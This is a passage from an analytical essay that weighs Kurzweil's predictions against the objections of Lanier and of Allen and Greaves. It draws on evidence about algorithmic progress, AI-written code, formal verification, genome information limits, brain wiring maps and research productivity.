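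These results support Kurzweil's claim that software can improve enormously. They also support Lanier's doubt that processor speed is enough, because the old programs solved few additional problems on faster machines. But progress is easier to measure in optimization, where a solver has a precise task and anyone can time it. A faster solver doesn't show that large systems have become less brittle or easier to change.

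### Algorithmic progress in AI

AI researchers estimate how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in language models over ten years, a period in which Moore's law would give a 32-fold gain. If the estimate is right, the algorithms improved much faster than the hardware, which is the opposite of Kurzweil's 2001 comparison.

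However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the gain depends heavily on the size of the training run, and could be only about 20-fold for small runs. For training runs of the size used in 2023, 72% of the gain, measured logarithmically, came from replacing LSTMs, networks that process text one step at a time, with transformers, which can process a whole passage in parallel during training. Most of the remaining gain came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

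The transformer looks like the sort of unforeseen intellectual achievement that Lanier said software would need. But its advantage grows with the amount of computation, so cheap hardware made the idea much more valuable. This fits Kurzweil's view that technologies speed one another up, and makes it hard to separate software's contribution from hardware's.

Estimates of the recent rate of software improvement differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put the yearly gain in efficiency at four- to eightfold, although one of its confidence intervals runs from no gain to a tenfold gain. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributed most progress at the frontier to computation, which had grown nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements that developers shared had contributed only a 7.5-fold gain. It also found that developers differed by up to 61-fold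 in how efficiently they used computation, so an estimate of shared progress may miss much of the progress that companies keep private.

Progress may have sped up since. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text from the company's own code after only the first stage of training. Since early 2026 the error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better algorithms and larger training runs both reduce this error, so the figure does not measure software progress alone. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposed the mundane explanation that OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The measure also omits some software progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for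 pacing the frontier*, noted that it excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code.

### Software in 2026

AI systems now write much of the software at the companies that build them. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae (2026) described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. At Kurzweil's six-year doubling time, a gain of that size would take about 33 years. But the amount of code is a poor measure of productivity, especially for anyone who shares Lanier's worry about bloat. The tools also do some tasks much better than others. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*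 that its agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

Kurzweil was right about self-organizing methods. The AI systems that write code are neural networks, and their abilities come mostly from training. They can usually make sense of a misspelled or badly worded request that would stop a conventional program. They also weaken Lanier's argument about layers, because developers retrain them within months and each generation can do many new things. But Lanier was right about lock-in. The data centers that train these networks mostly run Linux, and the code the networks write is usually conventional software that can break in the same ways as other software.

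The number of known flaws in software has risen sharply. Clubic (2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reported more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. Many of these flaws had been in the code for years, so the increase suggests that existing software was about as bad as Lanier thought and that people now have much better tools for finding flaws, rather than that software suddenly got worse. Flaws are being fixed more slowly than they are found. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

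The best evidence against Lanier's pessimism about reliability comes from formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has some property. Anthropic (2026) announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs. By comparison, experts had spent 20 person-years verifying one operating-system kernel, seL4. Proofs that take little work could address Lanier's complaint that software cannot be both reliable and modifiable, because a programmer could change the code and have the machine prove it correct again. The guarantees are still narrow. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a particular library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, but a program can meet that guarantee and still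 do something its users don't want.

Lanier still rejects the idea that AI is a new kind of being. *There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)* (Pangambam, 2026), a transcript of his interview on StarTalk, sums up his position in its title. He had set out that position in The New Yorker in 2023, describing language models as a form of social collaboration that combines people's work. He proposed that people should get credit, and sometimes payment, when a model relies on their contributions. By this reasoning, the programmers whose code trained Claude deserve some of the credit for the code it writes. That may be a good argument for paying them, but it doesn't establish how good the software is, which Lanier asked readers in 2000 to judge separately from his philosophy.

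## Whether the complexity of the brain slows progress

Lanier expected programmers to write the software of machine intelligence badly. Allen and Greaves expected that they would not know what to write, because nobody understood cognition well enough. AI Impacts laid out their argument as a list of premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
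2. To get the software, people must understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of neuroscience, which is unlikely.
4. Copying a brain requires knowing how its parts behave, and that knowledge is scarce and not growing exponentially.
5. AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch, and is not improving exponentially either.

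Allen and Greaves thought discovery was too irregular to follow a schedule. In the passages that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, they compared neuroscience to nuclear fusion and cancer research, where a late breakthrough can force scientists to revise what they thought was settled. One of their examples was long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons that are repeatedly active.

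Allen and Greaves called their second reason the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to go further. In *The Complexity Brake*, Kling quotes their comparison of the brain with a computer. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, whereas evolution and the environment have refined each circuit of the brain individually. Scientists find more variation the closer they look. Allen and Greaves thought the brake slowed AI research too, and expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

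The claim of a "complexity brake" is milder than its name suggests. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes a passage in which Allen and Greaves accepted that the brain is finite and obeys physical laws, so the rise in complexity must eventually end. They also said that powerful new theories would help determine the pace of progress. Since a good theory can make a field simpler, progress could speed up suddenly.

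AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves didn't measure how fast brain science and AI were progressing or how far they had to go. Without those measurements, slow progress toward a distant goal doesn't show that the goal won't be reached by a particular date. Kling, an economist, also applied the complexity brake to cancer and macroeconomics, but cancer shows another gap in the argument. The American death rate from cancer fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022, even as biologists kept finding the disease more complicated. Much of the fall came from less smoking and earlier detection, which didn't require a full theory of cancer.

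### Pessimism and the genome project

Kurzweil called Allen's attitude "scientist's pessimism". He had accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism" ten years earlier, borrowing the phrase from a colleague, Lucas Hendrich. In both replies he argued that people struggling with the next step underestimate what many steps will achieve.

In 2001, Kurzweil used the plan to sequence the human genome in 15 years as an example. He wrote that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and expected the rest to take hundreds of years. At a constant pace, the whole genome would have taken 10,000 years. But if the amount transcribed doubles every year, the total after *n* years is 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 ten-thousandths, and the work ends in a little over 13 years. The international project declared the genome essentially complete in 2003, though other researchers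 did not fill in the last 8% until 2022.

Sequencing suits this kind of forecast unusually well because every letter counts equally, so a machine that reads twice as fast halves the remaining time. Progress in understanding can't be measured this way, and more than twenty years after the project ended, biologists still don't know what much of the genome does. The example therefore supports Kurzweil's optimism about scanning brains much better than his optimism about explaining them. Specialists can also be too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

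Kurzweil also denied that a finer level of detail always makes a model more complicated. A complete model of one insulin-producing cell in the pancreas would be more complex than a model of how the whole organ regulates insulin. Engineers have built pumps that take over much of that regulation without simulating any cells. But they knew what the pancreas was for, so they knew which details to leave out. Finding out what each region computes is a large part of the problem for most of the brain.

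### Repetition in the brain

Kurzweil's best hope for a shortcut to understanding the brain was its repetitive structure. In a reply quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, he said the cortex has about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms, with massive redundancy in their connections. In Fortune's 2013 interview *Can we reverse engineer the brain*, he described the neocortex, the outer layer that makes up most of the human brain, as one module of about 100 neurons repeated some 300 million times, and said, "It all runs the same algorithm."

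This was a considerable change from 2001, when Kurzweil told Lanier that the brain consists of hundreds of regions, each with its own organization, types of neuron and methods. The newer numbers are also too high. They imply 30 billion neurons in the neocortex, but Azevedo and colleagues had already estimated about 16 billion for the whole cerebral cortex in *Equal Numbers of Neuronal and Nonneuronal Cells Make the Human Brain an Isometrically Scaled-Up Primate Brain* (2009).

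Some good evidence does support a common algorithm, however. Around 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed cells tuned to the orientation of lines, much as visual cortex does, and the ferrets could use it to see. So at least some of the differences between regions come from their inputs. If the whole neocortex uses a common algorithm, neuroscientists still have to solve a hard problem there, but only one instead of hundreds.

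### What a short genome implies

Kurzweil argued that the design of the brain cannot contain more information than the genome. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities and so requiring two bits, for a total of 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounded this to 800 million, and removing repetitions reduced it to the 23 million he gave Lanier. He gave Allen only "tens of millions". The biologist PZ Myers, in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, attacked a version in which the genome compresses to 50 million bytes and about half of that concerns the brain. That would account for the 25 million in Kurzweil's 2012 book.

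Lossless compression can't achieve the reduction Kurzweil attributed to it. Programs designed to compress DNA without loss shrink a human genome by only about a fifth, because the repeated sequences have mutated since they were copied and a lossless file has to record how each copy differs from the others. His figures are easier to defend as estimates of how much of the genome matters. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands and colleagues (2014) estimated the share that natural selection preserves. Applied to 750 million bytes, that share is about 61 million bytes, which is within the range Kurzweil gave in 2005.

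Myers objected that nobody could work out the brain's design from the genome alone, because proteins and cells build the brain by interacting with one another and with their surroundings. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to do so, and that researchers would have to study the brain itself. He was using the genome only to set an upper limit on the amount of information in the brain's design.

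Kurzweil's argument that the genome limits the complexity of the brain's design is nearly right. The shortest complete description of a newborn brain's design can be no longer than the combined length of the shortest complete descriptions of the genome and of everything else that development needs, including the egg cell and the womb. Random variation in the wiring adds detail to a brain but doesn't make its design more complex.

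But a short description can produce something very hard to understand. The rules of mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which determine when each square of a grid turns on or off, fit in a few lines. Yet the game's patterns can carry out any computation, so no general method can determine what an arbitrary pattern will eventually do. Twenty-five million bytes of instructions could generate a brain that is easy to explain or one that takes centuries, so we can't tell from the size of the genome how hard the brain will be to explain.

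Kurzweil told Allen that the brain's circuits could not all be unique, because the genome could not hold the "hundreds of trillions of bytes" needed to describe them. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing where every connection leads would take roughly 460 trillion bytes. This rules out a brain in which genes specify each circuit separately. But Allen and Greaves had written that environmental factors, as well as evolution, refined the circuits, and learning over a lifetime can make circuits differ without using any room in the genome.

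Kurzweil answered that as well, saying that AI systems also learn. An engineer would have to reproduce the brain's learning procedure but could leave the learned details to training. This is the most valuable part of the genome argument because it changes the question from whether anyone can understand an adult brain to whether anyone can find a good enough way to train a machine.

### How many interactions there are to study

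Christof Koch, the chief scientific officer of Allen's brain institute, quantified the complexity brake in *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012). He rejected the idea that computers would fully simulate the human brain within a decade and that people would then understand it. He wrote that living systems have huge numbers of dissimilar parts that interact over distances from nanometers to meters and times from microseconds to years. Allen's family foundation supported the work.

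The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explained Koch's calculation in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. The calculation uses Bell's number, which counts the ways of dividing a set of items into groups. Three items can be grouped in 5 ways and ten in 115,975. For the 2 million neurons that Koch assigned to the visual cortex, the number has nearly ten million digits. Koch estimated that the analysis would take about 10 million years, even if its speed kept rising as in Moore's law. An exponential trend adds digits at a steady rate, so even a very fast one takes a long time to reach a number with millions of digits.

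The estimate is far too pessimistic as a prediction of how long understanding will take. It counts every possible grouping, including the overwhelming majority in which nothing interesting happens. By the same calculation, nobody could understand a computer chip. Koch explained that people can because engineers group components into modules and need to consider only how the modules interact. If the visual cortex consisted of ten well-defined modules, there would be 115,975 groupings to examine instead of that ten-million-digit number.

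The brain may not divide so neatly. Jogalekar worried that its modules might change from moment to moment, in which case a map of them would soon be out of date. Koch was writing about a complete understanding of the brain, whereas Kurzweil wanted only enough to borrow its methods.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, responded to the complexity brake by arguing that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand, and that the resolution of brain scans was improving exponentially. If the pattern of a brain produces thought, a sufficiently detailed copy would think.

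Allen and Greaves had anticipated this with the example of a bird, which Big Think quotes. They argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also need to know how everything works together. Cannon answered that scans would eventually record activity as well as structure, and cited functional magnetic resonance imaging. This was a poor example because functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks changes in blood flow over seconds, usually in blocks of tissue that contain many thousands of neurons.

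Kurzweil told Allen that he had never proposed simulating a whole brain "bottom up" without understanding how it processes information. He wanted to learn how types of neurons work and how functional modules connect, and then use the brain's methods in AI. The economist Robin Hanson, who expects brain emulations, or "ems", to arrive before other human-level AI, thought Kurzweil's position fit his optimism. In *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that someone as optimistic as Kurzweil would naturally expect rapid progress in understanding the brain's organization. Emulation appeals more to pessimists like Hanson, who expect that understanding to take a very long time. Hanson thought an emulation could leave out most of the brain's chemistry, because the brain processes signals robustly.

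So Kurzweil's position depended more heavily on understanding than Hanson's did, and the complexity brake was a more serious objection to it.

### What brain science has achieved

In 2001 Kurzweil described having detailed models of the several hundred regions of the human brain within thirty years as "a conservative scenario". His main evidence was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modeled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. Watts's software could pick out one speaker against background noise, and his company later sold noise-suppression chips for mobile phones. So brain research can produce useful engineering, as Kurzweil said, but the great improvement in speech recognition after 2010 came mainly from training neural networks on large amounts of speech.

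Researchers have since mapped far more of the brain's wiring:

| Year | What researchers mapped or simulated | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 neurons |
| 2024 | Wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain | about 139,000 neurons |
| 2025 | Wiring of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex | about 200,000 cells, 523 million connections |
| 2025 | Simulation of a whole mouse cortex | 9 million neurons, 26 billion connections |

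Allen's institute took part in both mouse projects. For the wiring map, researchers also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. These recordings supply some of the information that Allen and Greaves said an anatomical diagram lacks. The simulation of the whole cortex ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Nobody had a complete wiring diagram of that cortex, so the simulation's builders used statistical rules to fill in most of the connections.

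The worm supports the bird example. Forty years after its wiring diagram appeared, nobody can predict everything the animal does from it, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is. Results from the fly are more encouraging. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole fly brain using the wiring diagram, estimates of which connections excite or inhibit, and very simple model neurons. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar and trigger feeding. A wiring diagram can therefore help explain some behavior, even when the model leaves out most of the biology.

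The number of neurons in the largest complete wiring diagram grew about 460-fold in the 38 years between the worm's diagram and the fly's. It doubled about every 4.3 years, whereas Kurzweil had claimed that the capabilities of brain scanning were doubling every year. At the slower rate, a diagram of the human brain's 86 billion neurons would be finished in about 2107. That estimate relies on only two diagrams, though, and mapping has sped up recently.

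Researchers have also distinguished more kinds of brain cells since Kurzweil wrote of "hundreds of types of neurons". In *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain*, Siletti and colleagues (2023) sorted human brain cells by gene activity and found more than 3,000 groups, most of them neurons. Allen and Greaves expected closer study to reveal such variety, though many of the groups may do much the same job. Kurzweil's forecast has about five years left and looks very unlikely to come true unless AI speeds up neuroscience enormously.

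### AI without a theory of cognition

Allen and Greaves were roughly right about neuroscience but overestimated how much it mattered to AI. They wrote that creating the software for a singularity "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Researchers built today's AI systems without that understanding, by choosing a general network design, giving it a simple goal such as predicting the next word, and training it on enormous amounts of data. They know every step of the training procedure, but only partly understand how the finished network produces its answers.

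Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT trains a language model with 124 million adjustable numbers, using about 600 lines of code and a large library of standard functions. The trained model takes up thousands of times more space than the 600 lines, and nobody could learn much about the knowledge stored in the model by reading the code. This supports Kurzweil's point that a small design can produce a complicated mind-like system, and also shows why a small design need not be easy to explain.

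The transformer, the design behind current language models, did not come from reverse engineering the brain, although artificial neurons borrow an idea from biology and some early image networks followed findings about the visual cortex. Kurzweil had allowed for this, telling Lanier that reverse engineering was not the only route to human-level AI and Allen that much AI work had progressed without significant insight into the brain. But in 2001 he also called reverse engineering a "critical source of knowledge", and it turned out to be much less important than he claimed.

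Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* makes the same point about flight. It argues that someone could have forecast powered flight quite well by asking when engines would match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, despite how little people knew about birds. Aircraft builders could get off the ground without simulating a bird. They did have to learn about wings and control, however, and one successful case doesn't show that raw power is always the right measure.

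In 2011, Allen and Greaves also argued that AI was brittle. In a passage that Fookeer quotes, they noted that a chess program could not use its skill to play other games, and that a medical program filled with anatomical knowledge could not deduce that a tightrope walker would have a great sense of balance. Current language models make that deduction easily. They acquired such general knowledge through training, although Allen and Greaves had expected it to require a much deeper theory of the mind.

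### Whether research is getting harder

The complexity brake might still apply to AI research itself. Economists have found something like it in many fields. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the rate of progress with the number of researchers needed to sustain it. Keeping up Moore's law had come to take 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. There were roughly 21 doublings in between, so each took on average about 15% more research effort than the one before.

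Moore's law nevertheless continued for decades, because the chip industry kept hiring. In a simple model, the resources needed for the next step grow as e<sup>*bx*</sup>, where *x* is the number of steps completed, while the resources available after *t* years grow as e<sup>*gt*</sup>. The rate of progress is then e<sup>*gt*−*bx*</sup>, and *x* settles into steady growth of *g*/*b* steps a year. If each step doubles a chip's performance, performance then grows exponentially. If resources stop growing, *x* rises only as the logarithm of time. Allen and Greaves could therefore be right that each step gets harder, and Kurzweil right that progress stays exponential, as long as resources keep growing.

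Funding trends have recently been more favorable for AI than for neuroscience. Funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the main American program for developing tools to study the brain, fell from $680 million in 2023 to $402 million in 2024, while the cost of training leading AI models was rising 3.5-fold a year. AI companies also use their own systems to do research, which lets them do more of it without adding people.

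Something like the complexity brake also appears in the training of language models. According to standard scaling laws, each equal reduction in a model's prediction error takes a larger increase in computation than the one before. Models have kept improving, but AI companies have also put much more computation and labor into each generation, so the improvement doesn't show that research has become easier.

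AI systems still fail at a lot of ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best system at the time did so on only 2.5% of the projects. Newer systems do much better but still fall short on many of them.
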